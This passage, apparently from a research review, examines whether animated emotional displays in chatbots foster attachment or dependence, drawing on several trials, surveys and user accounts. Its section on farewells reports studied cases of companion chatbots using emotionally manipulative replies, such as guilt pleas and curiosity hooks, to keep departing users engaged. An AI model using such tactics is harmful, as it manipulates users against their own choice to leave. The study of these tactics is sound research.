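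Researchers can, in principle, check an emotional display against a human sender's feelings, although software can misjudge those feelings and senders can pretend. Aoki and colleagues could measure misunderstanding because they had the sender's own view of each message. For a chatbot, researchers can check whether users see the emotion the designer intended, but it is disputed whether the chatbot has any feeling for the display to match.

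However that dispute is settled, tears that software adds to every apology will appear whether or not the chatbot feels anything, so the ratio in the formula is 1. A user may easily recognise the sadness, but the tears are no evidence that the chatbot feels it. Fischer similarly objects to robots that act happy or sad without being in either state, calling the signal "misleading at best, if not manipulative".

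Misleading displays can also protect the reputation of a partner that behaves badly. In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021), 711 people played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners with a good, bad or unknown reputation. Extortionists who began with a good reputation kept it if they displayed cooperative emotions, even though participants had experienced the extortion themselves. Overall, behaviour affected reputation much more than emotion did. Still, a chatbot that cries whenever it loses a file might keep a user's goodwill for longer than its performance warrants.

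One reply is that an emotional display doesn't have to imply a feeling. Much human expression follows convention. *Emotion Expression in HRI*, a paper on robots, cites evidence that bowlers smile when they turn to face their team-mates, not when they hit the pins. Fischer gives the example of someone who stumbles and says "oops", which lets onlookers know that she doesn't usually walk like that. Chiang and Gomez-Zara note that people can use emoji to replace words or ideas without adding any emotion. On this view, a drooping balloon marks bad news, as the word "unfortunately" does in a letter from a bank.

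This reply is convincing only if users understand the display as a mark of tone. Fischer considers this an empirical question and notes that even children know quite well that a robot is a machine. But animation made An and colleagues' chatbot seem more like a human with its own emotions, so at least some people may see the display as more than a mark of tone.

The design of the cue probably matters. An and colleagues found that people reliably recognised sadness only in the balloons that cried. But tears suggest that somebody is crying, so a balloon that merely sinks is easier to defend as a mark of tone. Designers may have to choose between the clearest cue and the one least likely to suggest a suffering character.

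Even a conventional display can mislead users about what a system can do. "Oops" implies that a mistake is unusual, which is false if the chatbot makes it every day. Fischer also warns that people infer other abilities from the ones a machine displays. For example, a robot that asks how someone is feeling seems able to understand the answer. A balloon that droops when a user mentions a death could suggest that the chatbot understands how serious the loss is, even if the software has only detected the word "funeral".

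### Understanding and bonding from the same cue

A single cue can produce both comprehension and bonding. De Melo and Carnevale's team distinguish reasoning about an emotional display from catching or reacting to the emotion itself, and say that the two may occur together. A user could see a balloon droop, realise that her request has failed, and feel touched by the apparent regret. Chiang and Gomez-Zara cite an Adobe survey in which 91 per cent of respondents said that emoji made it easier to express themselves, and 75 per cent felt more connected to people who used them.

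Each effect can also occur without the other. The particle animations stirred people's feelings more than emoticons did, but did not seem significantly better at communicating emotion. In *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions*, another study of the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's expressions strongly affected how players felt, and its choices strongly affected what they did. An emotional display could make a user fonder of a chatbot even if she sensibly ignores the display when deciding whether to trust the chatbot with her files.

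Closeness to a chatbot may in turn help users understand its emotional cues. Chiang and Gomez-Zara describe how people who know each other well give an emoji a private meaning, so the same emoji means different things to a sister and a colleague. Someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot for months might similarly learn that a certain drooping animation usually precedes a refusal. She would then understand the animation better than a new user does, and sharing a private meaning with the chatbot might make her feel closer to it.

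Understanding could also weaken a bond. A user who discovers that the word "sorry" triggers the tears may find them less touching. But Fogg and Nass's participants enjoyed a computer's flattery even though they knew it had nothing to do with their work, so she might still like the tears.

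## Trials that measured dependence or continued use

Several research teams have followed chatbot users for weeks, long enough to look for signs of dependence. They varied the chatbot's voice, its wording, or whether people used a chatbot at all. None varied animation, so their results apply only by analogy to animated emotional cues such as a crying balloon.

### An expressive voice

An emotional voice is the closest analogy to animated emotional cues, because it can also add feeling to a message without changing the words. Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in one of three ways for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. One group typed, another talked with a neutral voice, and the third talked with a voice meant to be emotionally engaging. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations, or conversations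 about anything they liked.

The trial's two published versions reach different conclusions. In the March 2025 version, the researchers reported that, after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who used text. In the October revision, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions on dependence, problematic use, loneliness or time spent with other people. Some stored copies labelled as the revision still contain the March text, so people who cite the trial may mean either conclusion.

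The revision found no detectable difference between conditions in how people felt at the end. This doesn't mean that the versions of the chatbot were too alike, because an analysis of the conversations showed that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently from one condition to another.

According to the revision, people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to have worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of voices, because the researchers did not decide who would be a heavy user. Long conversations may make people dependent, but people who already feel a need for the chatbot will also talk to it for longer, and a bad month could increase both. In the revision, people who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to be more dependent on it. This could be because liking a chatbot leads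 to needing it, or because people come to like what they need.

### Why adjusting for time can mislead

The March finding about the engaging voice came from an analysis that looked reasonable but was flawed. According to the March version, people who used text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the chatbot, and people who had the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes. Since the researchers assigned the voices at random, the voice itself probably caused much of this extra use.

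Adjusting for time means comparing voice users with text users who spent equally long with the chatbot. This comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Six minutes a day is typical for someone with the engaging voice, but a text user who spends six minutes is keener than most text users. If keen users are also more prone to dependence, text users will look worse than voice users who spent the same time.

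An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Let k be the number of minutes by which a person exceeds the average for her group, and suppose that the voice has no effect on dependence at all:

text users: minutes = 4.35 + k

voice users: minutes = 6.16 + k

everyone: dependence = 1.5 + 0.1 × k

Both groups then have an average dependence of 1.5. But at 6.16 minutes a day, a text user has a k of 1.81 and a dependence score of about 1.68, while a voice user has a k of zero and a score of 1.5. After adjusting for time, a researcher would conclude that the voice lowers dependence by 0.18 points, even though it has no effect on dependence.

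The adjustment can also hide a real effect. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by getting them to talk for longer, holding time constant removes that effect. Van Driel's adjustment for how human his chatbot seemed had a similar weakness. A researcher who wants to know whether a voice matters apart from the extra time would need to fix the length of the conversations in advance. The unadjusted comparison is usually more useful for someone deciding whether to release a feature, because users who get the feature will also talk for longer.

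Fang and colleagues took the trial's baseline after a week of use. Any effect that appeared in that week would already be part of the baseline, so a comparison of later scores that adjusted for the baseline would miss some or all of that effect. For a novel cue like a crying balloon, most of the effect may occur in the first few days.

### What the null result can exclude

With three equal groups, there were about 327 people per group, and the March version gives a standard deviation of 0.73 points for dependence on its five-point scale. Turning round the sample-size formula used earlier for the balloon experiments gives the smallest difference that a simple comparison of two groups would detect four times out of five:

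d ≈ √(15.7 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations

0.22 × 0.73 ≈ 0.16 points

A difference of 0.16 points is small for an individual. It would result if four in five people in one group raised their answer to one of the five statements by a single point. But it could also result if one person in 25 went from the lowest answer to the highest on every statement and nobody else changed. The second case would be alarming, and a trial of this size could still fail to detect it.

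In a simple comparison, an observed difference has to reach about 0.11 points to be statistically significant. If it had fallen just short of that, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.22 points. The trial would almost certainly have detected a half-point increase in the average from an engaging voice over four weeks, but it might well have missed an increase of a tenth of a point.

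The null result is almost uninformative about effects as small as those in the earlier worked example. Detecting the invented effect of 0.0225 standard deviations would require about 31,000 people per group, roughly 95 times as many as Fang and colleagues had. Even the larger invented effect of 0.0975, which allowed closeness to raise dependence directly, would require about 1,650 per group. University researchers would struggle to recruit 62,000 people for a month. A company with millions of users could run a trial that size fairly easily by turning an animation off for some of them, although it would also have to ask them how they felt.

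### Using a chatbot compared with not using one

Everyone in Fang and colleagues' trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one at all makes people dependent. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a chatbot with another phone activity. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 people finished the study. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done the daily task, and on average they did it more than six days a week.

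Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had kept playing the word games or using Replika. Sixty-five people in each group replied. Forty of the word-game players (62 per cent) had continued for at least a while, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22 per cent). Only six people said they were still using Replika. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and they found it considerably less habit-forming.

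This is good evidence against the idea that most people who use a companion chatbot for a few weeks will find it hard to stop. It is weaker evidence about emotional dependence, because the follow-up measured continued use and not whether anyone missed the chatbot. Someone can do a crossword every morning for years and feel only mild annoyance when the website is down. One of the six remaining Replika users, however, might have been unable to give it up, and the overall percentages would be the same. The participants had also agreed to take whichever task the researchers gave them, and most may never have wanted an artificial companion.

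Before participants in the study knew which task they would get, they rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". Among participants assigned to Replika, those who wanted this more later attributed more human qualities to the chatbot over the three weeks, such as consciousness and the capacity to feel love or pain. The correlation was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among people who played word games, the same desire was almost unrelated to how humanlike they found the games (0.07), although some did attribute mental states to them.

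This fits the proposal by Epley and colleagues that people who lack social connection are readier to see human qualities in things. However, loneliness itself, measured with a standard 20-item questionnaire, did not predict how humanlike people found Replika (a correlation of 0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the motivation to connect matters instead, and that some lonely people have lost it. The Replika group had only 78 people, so the true correlation for loneliness could be as high as about 0.2, and the result does not rule out a role for loneliness.

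The finding is relevant to animation because everyone in the Replika group used the same product, so the differences between them came from the users themselves. Any effect of an animated cue would be on top of those differences. It is unclear whether that effect would be larger for people who want company or for people who don't and so have brought less feeling to the chatbot themselves.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their social lives more, and mostly for the better, but seeing it as humanlike was not related to their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health. The Replika group as a whole did not differ significantly from the word-game group in loneliness or social health. It did report a stronger desire for company after one week and two weeks (1.94 against 1.49 out of 5 in the second week), but the difference had disappeared by the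 end of the trial. If the chatbot makes people want company without satisfying that desire, that could matter for dependence, because they may turn to it again. Guingrich and Graziano, however, interpret the rise as a desire to connect with other people.

### Attachment without measurable dependence

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, measured attachment and dependence separately and found different results for each. For five weeks, 89 people used one of four general-purpose chatbots for at least ten minutes a day to talk about topics such as stress, health and relationships. Another 60 people used AI and the internet as they normally would. The researchers told the first group to use text only, so a chatbot's voice can't explain the results.

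Agreement with the statement "I feel attached to" the chatbot rose by 61 per cent among the active users and by 28 per cent in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points. These figures are percentages of the starting score, so they sound larger than the changes they describe. For example, going from 1 to 2 on a five-point scale counts as a rise of 100 per cent. At the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached. One of the five suggested activities was trying to build a friendship or a deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. This may also have affected the results, because users who had spent a month following that suggestion had a reason to report some success.

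Dependence rose by about 9 per cent in both groups, and about 15 per cent of each group had at least one of five symptoms at the end. The scale covered excessive use, loss of control and harm to other parts of life as well as withdrawal, so it resembles a measure of behavioural addiction more than one of emotional dependence. Withdrawal, which is the closest to distress at separation, rose by 18 per cent among active users and 16 per cent in the comparison group. But the estimate of the difference is so imprecise that the true figure could be from 16 points lower to 21 points higher among active users. The study therefore shows that people can become more attached without becoming noticeably more dependent in five weeks, but it can't rule out some increase in dependence.

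Averages leave out individual experiences like that of one participant, who wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." It had offered support and validation, and had information that close friends did not. The participant's account does not mention how the chatbot looked.

Chandra and colleagues also asked each week how much the chatbot behaved and talked like a human. People whose ratings rose more also tended to become more attached (a correlation of 0.43). This would be expected if humanlike cues produced attachment. But all the active users had plain text interfaces, and the researchers did not vary how humanlike the chatbots were within a given product. People may also start to describe a chatbot in more human terms after they grow fond of it.

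A few participants suggested that a richer interface would have made a difference. Of the 45 active users whose attachment rose, 21 denied that the attachment was emotional. Some attributed this to the chatbot's unnatural style, particularly in a text-only interface, and others to its limited emotional intelligence or the lack of shared experiences. Animation might make the chatbot seem somewhat more natural, but it could not supply shared experiences. People are also not very good at knowing why they didn't feel something, so these explanations are a reason to test animation in an experiment but only weak evidence of its effect.

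### Warmer and colder wording

The strongest evidence that a design feature can affect how people feel about separation comes from a trial that tested wording. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation.

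The researchers controlled the model's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal values as it processes text. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1, with about 400 people at each. They used a vector instead of instructing the model to be friendly because a participant can undo an instruction by asking the model to behave differently. In tests, the steered model largely kept its manner when a user asked it to change.

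A relationship-seeking model's replies expressed a personality, simulated emotion, and included jokes and claims of lived experience. They also included more self-disclosure over time and showed interest in the user. A crying balloon also displays simulated emotion, but the model combined it with these other behaviors and conveyed all of them in words.

Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. Those with relationship-seeking models scored 6.04 points higher on average than those with relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 10.34 points higher on feeling understood and 2.71 points higher on reliance on the model. At the end of the month, their inclination to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 points higher. In a separate study of people who had just one conversation, this difference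 was 1.29 points a month later and not significant.

This result and Fang and colleagues' null result can both be right. A difference of 6.04 points out of 100 is equivalent to only 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Kirk and colleagues compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, which is a bigger contrast than two voices for the same ChatGPT. Sadness that the week's conversations are over is also a much milder feeling to admit to than "an unbearable emptiness". Kirk and colleagues also had about 800 people on each side of the comparison. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points for answers to their question, the effect would be about 0.2 standard deviations, and a trial with 327 people in each group would miss an effect of that size more than a quarter of the time.

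Liking and wanting moved in different directions. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings had fallen somewhat for the relationship-seeking models and risen for the others. Sadness at the end of the week rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all the models, and faster with those that sought a relationship. If users no longer found a crying balloon charming after a month of testing, a designer could not conclude that it had stopped affecting attachment.

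Most of the rise in sadness, though, came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good and not just for the weekend. The same question then referred to a bigger loss, so some of the attachment that seemed new may have existed earlier.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four profiles according to whether their liking and wanting of the model went up or down. Twenty-three per cent wanted the model more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency forming. Chance fluctuations probably inflate that percentage, because even people who hardly changed had to be put in one of the four profiles. The comparison between groups is more useful. About one more person fitted this profile for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was about one more person in every 11 when people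 who had a relationship-seeking model and talked about emotional topics were compared with people who had a relationship-avoiding model and talked about politics.

After a month, the relationship-seeking models had no discernible effect on emotional health (an estimate of 0 ± 0.05 standard deviations). This makes the results harder to describe as harm, but it also removes the most obvious defence of relationship-seeking behaviour, that people want more of it because it does them good.

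Three measures of attachment (sadness, liking and the desire for future companionship) peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5 and fell at full strength. Neither the threshold reading of CASA, which implies little change, nor the graded reading, which implies a further rise, predicts this decline. Kirk and colleagues compare it to the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become unpleasant when they look almost human. Users may simply be put off when a language model claims to have had a childhood.

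None of these trials tested whether animated emotion works like added warmth. If it does, its effect would depend on how warm the chatbot already is. Animated tears might make a curt customer-service bot more appealing but make an already effusive companion too warm for people to enjoy. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was as warm as their model at a strength of about 0.28, which leaves some room for more warmth to increase attachment, but not much.

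Short experiments can also miss effects that take time to appear. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people were more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, by 4.93 points out of 100, while people who had a single conversation showed no significant change. An and colleagues found that people who watched an animated chatbot for 83 seconds mildly agreed that it seemed to have its own emotions. Over a month, that impression might fade or become a belief.

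### Saying goodbye

Both hypotheses about animation ultimately concern how people behave when they have to leave the chatbot. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could choose to say goodbye to the model. This took time and earned them nothing, but 44 per cent did it.

The odds that someone said goodbye to the chatbot were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one. CASA can explain the goodbyes as politeness toward computers, but politeness alone should make them about as common after one conversation as after twenty. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the difference in goodbyes. People who said goodbye were also much sadder that the conversations were over than people who did not (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100).

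People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but also fairly often to the coldest one, so the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly overall between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models. At the coldest setting, 15.8 per cent of people felt worse after saying goodbye, compared with no more than 3.5 per cent at the other settings. Some people probably say goodbye out of affection and others out of politeness, and counting goodbyes doesn't distinguish between these motives.

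A chatbot's replies can also make leaving harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user on six popular companion apps and, after four exchanges, say it was leaving. The researchers judged 37.4 per cent of the replies from five of the apps to be emotionally manipulative, and none of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

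They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. After talking with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, each participant sent a farewell, received one of six replies, and could either end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
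| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that it was still waiting for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to leave, because it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The plea ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), which most resembles a crying balloon, had the smallest effect. The most effective reply showed hardly any emotion and worked by making people curious.

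De Freitas and colleagues also asked people how they felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt had no detectable role. The result for guilt counts against Reeves and Nass's idea that users want to spare a character's feelings, at least when they have known the character for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually needs an established relationship. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

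Participants' replies look much like the politeness that CASA describes. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and classed 42.8 per cent of the participants as polite. After the plea, the share was 54.2 per cent. One person who had already made clear that the conversation was over told the chatbot to take care of itself. Others were less kind, and one cheerfully told Jessie that it was about to stop existing. Three quarters of the 250 repeated that they were leaving.

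For the most part, then, a display of distress as users were leaving drew a courteous sentence or two from them. Half a minute of extra use is not dependence, and it isn't obviously a step towards it. In another of their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app, and that needy or coercive language had some of the worst effects. A balloon that wept whenever a user tried to leave might keep her for another thirty seconds but lead her to quit the app within a month. It could also do harm less noticeably than a written plea, since a user can object to a sentence like "Please don't leave" but may hardly notice a droop. An experimenter could test this by having the chatbot send everyone the same friendly goodbye while the balloon droops for only half of them.

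### From voice and wording to animation

A relationship-seeking model uses words to ask how a job interview went, confide something about itself and give the user a reason to reply, none of which an animated balloon can do by sobbing. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a picture-labelling chatbot, emotional wording clearly raised empathy, but emoji had no detected effect on it. The 6.04 points in Kirk and colleagues' trial are therefore not an estimate of the effect of animated tears.

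It is more useful as a rough ceiling. Suppose that simulated emotion accounted for a quarter of that effect and that an animated display worked as well as a written one. Both are guesses, and the second is generous. The animation would then add about 1.5 points out of 100, or 0.05 standard deviations if the standard deviation were again 30 points. Detecting that would take about 6,300 people in each group, which is feasible but more than any of these trials had. This reasoning fails if tears and words reinforce each other, for instance if users believe a written "I'll miss you" only when the balloon also droops.

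The voice trial is a better match, particularly its comparison of an engaging voice with a neutral one. Both groups heard speech, which differed mainly in how much feeling it conveyed. Users also have to listen to a voice to get the message, whereas they can read a balloon's text and ignore its movement. If four weeks of an emotionally engaging voice did not raise dependence by enough to detect, a few seconds of movement around a text message seems unlikely to have a large average effect.

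This inference is much safer for a balloon than for an avatar. A companion with an animated face can hold the user's gaze, smile when she opens the app and look upset when she closes it. Unlike an expressive voice or warm wording, the face gives her someone to look at, and perhaps someone to picture when the app is closed.

The participants in these trials may also not represent people who seek out artificial companions. Researchers paid them to use a chatbot the researchers had picked, mostly for ten minutes a day or less. Only Chandra and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were lonelier than average. People who seek out an artificial companion want company more than the typical participant does, and wanting company predicted anthropomorphism in Guingrich and Graziano's study. An animated display of concern could have no measurable effect on a thousand volunteers and still affect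 someone who opens the app at night because nobody else is awake.

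## Usage data, surveys and users' accounts

Most people in these trials used a chatbot because researchers asked them to. Company records, surveys and online forums include people who chose to use one, some of whom have talked to it for years. But researchers didn't assign these people to a particular chatbot or interface, so a link between what they used and how they felt may only reflect differences between the people who chose each one.

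### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Alongside their trial, the OpenAI and MIT researchers studied how people ordinarily use ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They analysed more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. A language model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot used a pet name like "sweetie". The model can get these wrong, for example by mistaking a love letter that a user is drafting for affection towards ChatGPT.

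The researchers focused mainly on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with ChatGPT in real time. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", each of whom had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users showed every kind of emotional sign more often, and a few signs, including pet names, more than twice as often.

Even so, most power users rarely had emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 of them who spoke mainly English. For most signs of emotional engagement, the majority of these users showed the sign in almost none of their conversations, often fewer than 1 per cent. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for seeking support may not be the same 600 people as the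 top tenth for expressing affection.

Harm to so small a group is easy to miss in an average. If an animated display raised dependence by half a standard deviation in one user in a hundred (invented figures) and had no effect on anyone else, a trial of ordinary users would need about 630,000 people in each group to detect the effect. A trial of only the susceptible users would need about 64 in each group. Phang and colleagues recommend studying the most engaged users for a similar reason.

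They also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Only a minority of each group considered ChatGPT a friend. Power users were slightly more likely to do so, and were slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had first been available only on phones. The researchers could match about 400 respondents to their conversations. In this group, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection for it, sought its support and attributed human qualities to it more often than the others did.

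Phang and colleagues followed the power users for three months to see whether their conversations became more emotional. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most showed little change or a decline, and a small group showed an increase. This gives little support to the idea that long use steadily draws most people into an emotional relationship. But the researchers selected users on a day of unusually heavy use, so some may have entered the group at an emotional time and then returned to normal. The researchers also could not tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from events in users' lives.

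Their comparison of voice and text shows how easily usage data can mislead about whether a humanlike voice makes people more emotional. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. But when the researchers assigned people to voice or text at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

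If a company found that users who switch on an animated character have more emotional conversations than users who leave it off, the difference might have existed before anyone saw the character. Usage data can show who has emotional conversations with a chatbot and how often. To measure the character's effect, the company would have to choose at random which users see it.

### Chatbots that seem to have needs

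Users' own accounts can reveal feelings that a researcher would not have thought to ask about. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. They used grounded theory, developing their categories from the posts instead of starting with a fixed list.

"Too Human and Not Human Enough" reports evidence of harm from emotional dependence on Replika that resembled dependence on another person. Users felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions of its own, and that they had to attend to them. The researchers call this role-taking and think it distinguishes dependence on Replika from other kinds of dependence on technology.

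Role-taking matters for animation because only some displays suggest that the chatbot needs something. If a chatbot's animated balloon droops when a user describes a bad day, the movement seems sympathetic, and if it droops because the chatbot has lost her letter, it seems apologetic. But if the balloon droops when she says goodnight, or brightens only when she returns after three days away, it suggests that the chatbot suffers without her and that she can relieve this by coming back. Displays of longing are therefore more worrying than displays of sadness in general, even when the movement is identical.

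De Freitas and colleagues did not detect any role for guilt in keeping people talking to a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes. The Replika posts suggest that a sense of obligation can develop in a longer relationship, where a nightly display of longing would also have the most opportunity to keep the user talking.

Trials may miss this form of dependence. Fang and colleagues asked about craving but left out the part of the couples' scale about giving way to the other person. A user who opens the app every evening so that her companion won't be sad might not crave its company. Researchers testing animated displays of longing should therefore also ask users whether they feel responsible for the chatbot and whether they would feel guilty about leaving it.

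Laestadius and colleagues chose posts that were relevant to mental health, so their study can't show how common role-taking is among Replika users. It also can't show how much an animated display contributes, because a user may feel obliged to comfort a chatbot that writes that it has been lonely, even without any animation. The posts are good evidence that some users come to feel this way and a good reason to test displays of longing in an experiment.

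### Seeing a chatbot as humanlike

Surveys can reach more people than interviews and can quantify the link between anthropomorphism and attachment, but they rarely measure cues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism from anthropomorphic design, the humanlike features built into a system. Movement can encourage anthropomorphism. The paper cites a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people watched triangles and circles move and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. But a survey respondent who calls a chatbot caring may be thinking of its words, voice or quick replies, and two people using the same still balloon may disagree completely.

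Dagnino and colleagues found three studies that measured problematic AI use in terms of an emotional bond. In these studies, people with more problematic use tended to see the AI as warmer, more sentient, more trustworthy or more emotionally intelligent. Petrova (2025), in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, describes a study in which conversational AI users who worried more about rejection in their relationships reported more problematic use. The link seemed stronger among those who had formed an emotional bond with the AI and tended to see it as humanlike.

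Chandra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between changes in perceived human likeness and changes in attachment. Variation in one change therefore accounts statistically for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other (0.43 squared is 0.18). The link is substantial, but animation can't explain it because the interfaces were plain text.

Experiments that vary the cues themselves tend to find modest effects. A 2026 scoping review by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues on the ethics of anthropomorphising conversational agents describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments with text-based chatbots. On average, humanlike cues had a small positive effect across outcomes such as trust, rapport and behaviour, and the effect depended partly on whether the cues were verbal. These outcomes are not the same as attachment, so the effects aren't directly comparable with the survey correlations.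 Still, designers should not assume that adding a humanlike cue will produce as much attachment as those correlations seem to suggest.

*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, found that people formed deep attachments to the chatbots while denying that they had "real" human qualities. Dependence therefore does not always follow the route described earlier, in which a user first attributes an emotion to the chatbot and then feels closer to it. An animated display might still make the conversation more enjoyable for these users, as flattery pleases people even when they know it is empty.

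Surveys can also make attachment look more common than usage data do. The website Silicon Canals describes a 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, in which at least a third reported some behaviour related to attachment. This is compatible with the finding that emotional conversations were rare among most of ChatGPT's power users, because the survey counted anyone who reported even one such behaviour, whereas Phang and colleagues measured the share of each person's conversations. Their data also came from late 2024, and more people may have started using chatbots for emotional support since then.

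### Whether attachment or anthropomorphism comes first

A correlation between seeing a chatbot as humanlike and depending on it doesn't show that the first causes the second. The causation may run the other way, since users who have grown fond of a chatbot may begin to describe it as kind or thoughtful. A third factor, such as loneliness, may also cause both.

Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody. She wants company, so she talks to a chatbot most evenings and readily sees concern in its drooping balloon. Her sister, who has plenty of friends, uses the same chatbot to plan meals and sees only a moving shape. A survey of many people like these two would find that those who see more feeling in the balloon also use the chatbot more and would miss it more. But if the developer stopped animating the balloon, the first woman would probably still use the chatbot more than her sister,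 and she might see just as much concern in its words.

A common cause can produce a noticeable correlation by itself. If two things are linked only through a third, and the links are linear, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with the third. Guingrich and Graziano found a correlation of 0.40 between wanting company and seeing Replika as humanlike. Suppose, as an invented figure, that wanting company also had a correlation of 0.40 with dependence:

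0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

A survey would then show a correlation of 0.16 between seeing humanity in the chatbot and depending on it, even if neither affected the other. With 1,000 respondents, this correlation would be highly statistically significant.

Researchers often try to solve this problem by adjusting for loneliness, but that may be the wrong variable. In Guingrich and Graziano's study, scores on a standard loneliness questionnaire were almost unrelated to how humanlike people found Replika. Adjusting for those scores would leave nearly all of the invented correlation in place, because it came from people wanting company at that moment.

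This reasoning also limits what a common cause can explain. To produce a correlation of 0.43 on its own, a common cause would need a correlation of about 0.66 with each of the two measures, which is high for questions about feelings. Reverse causation is not limited in this way, so if growing attached to a chatbot makes people see it as more human, that alone could produce the whole correlation.

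Several studies suggest that people's circumstances influence whether they turn to chatbots. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 active users, who often reported starting during a period of loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) reports a survey of 277 active users of AI companions and treats intimacy as a way of coping with loneliness that varies with age and attachment style. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who had less social contact at the start later used ChatGPT for longer, but the correlation was only −0.09.

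Influence may also run in the other direction. The Aalto researchers compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups and found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the Replika users' posts. They present the comparison as an attempt to measure a causal effect. It is better than a single survey, but it could still mislead if Replika users were going through breakups or bereavements that the other groups were not. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found positive links between chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

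More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem of working out which effect comes first. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a study of students who use conversational AI to learn, places attachment before trust in a chain of effects, although older theories put trust first. If researchers ask about both at the same time, the answers will usually fit either order. Repeated surveys can show which changes first, but researchers would have to vary the drooping balloon in an experiment to learn whether it starts the process.

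### When a chatbot's personality changes

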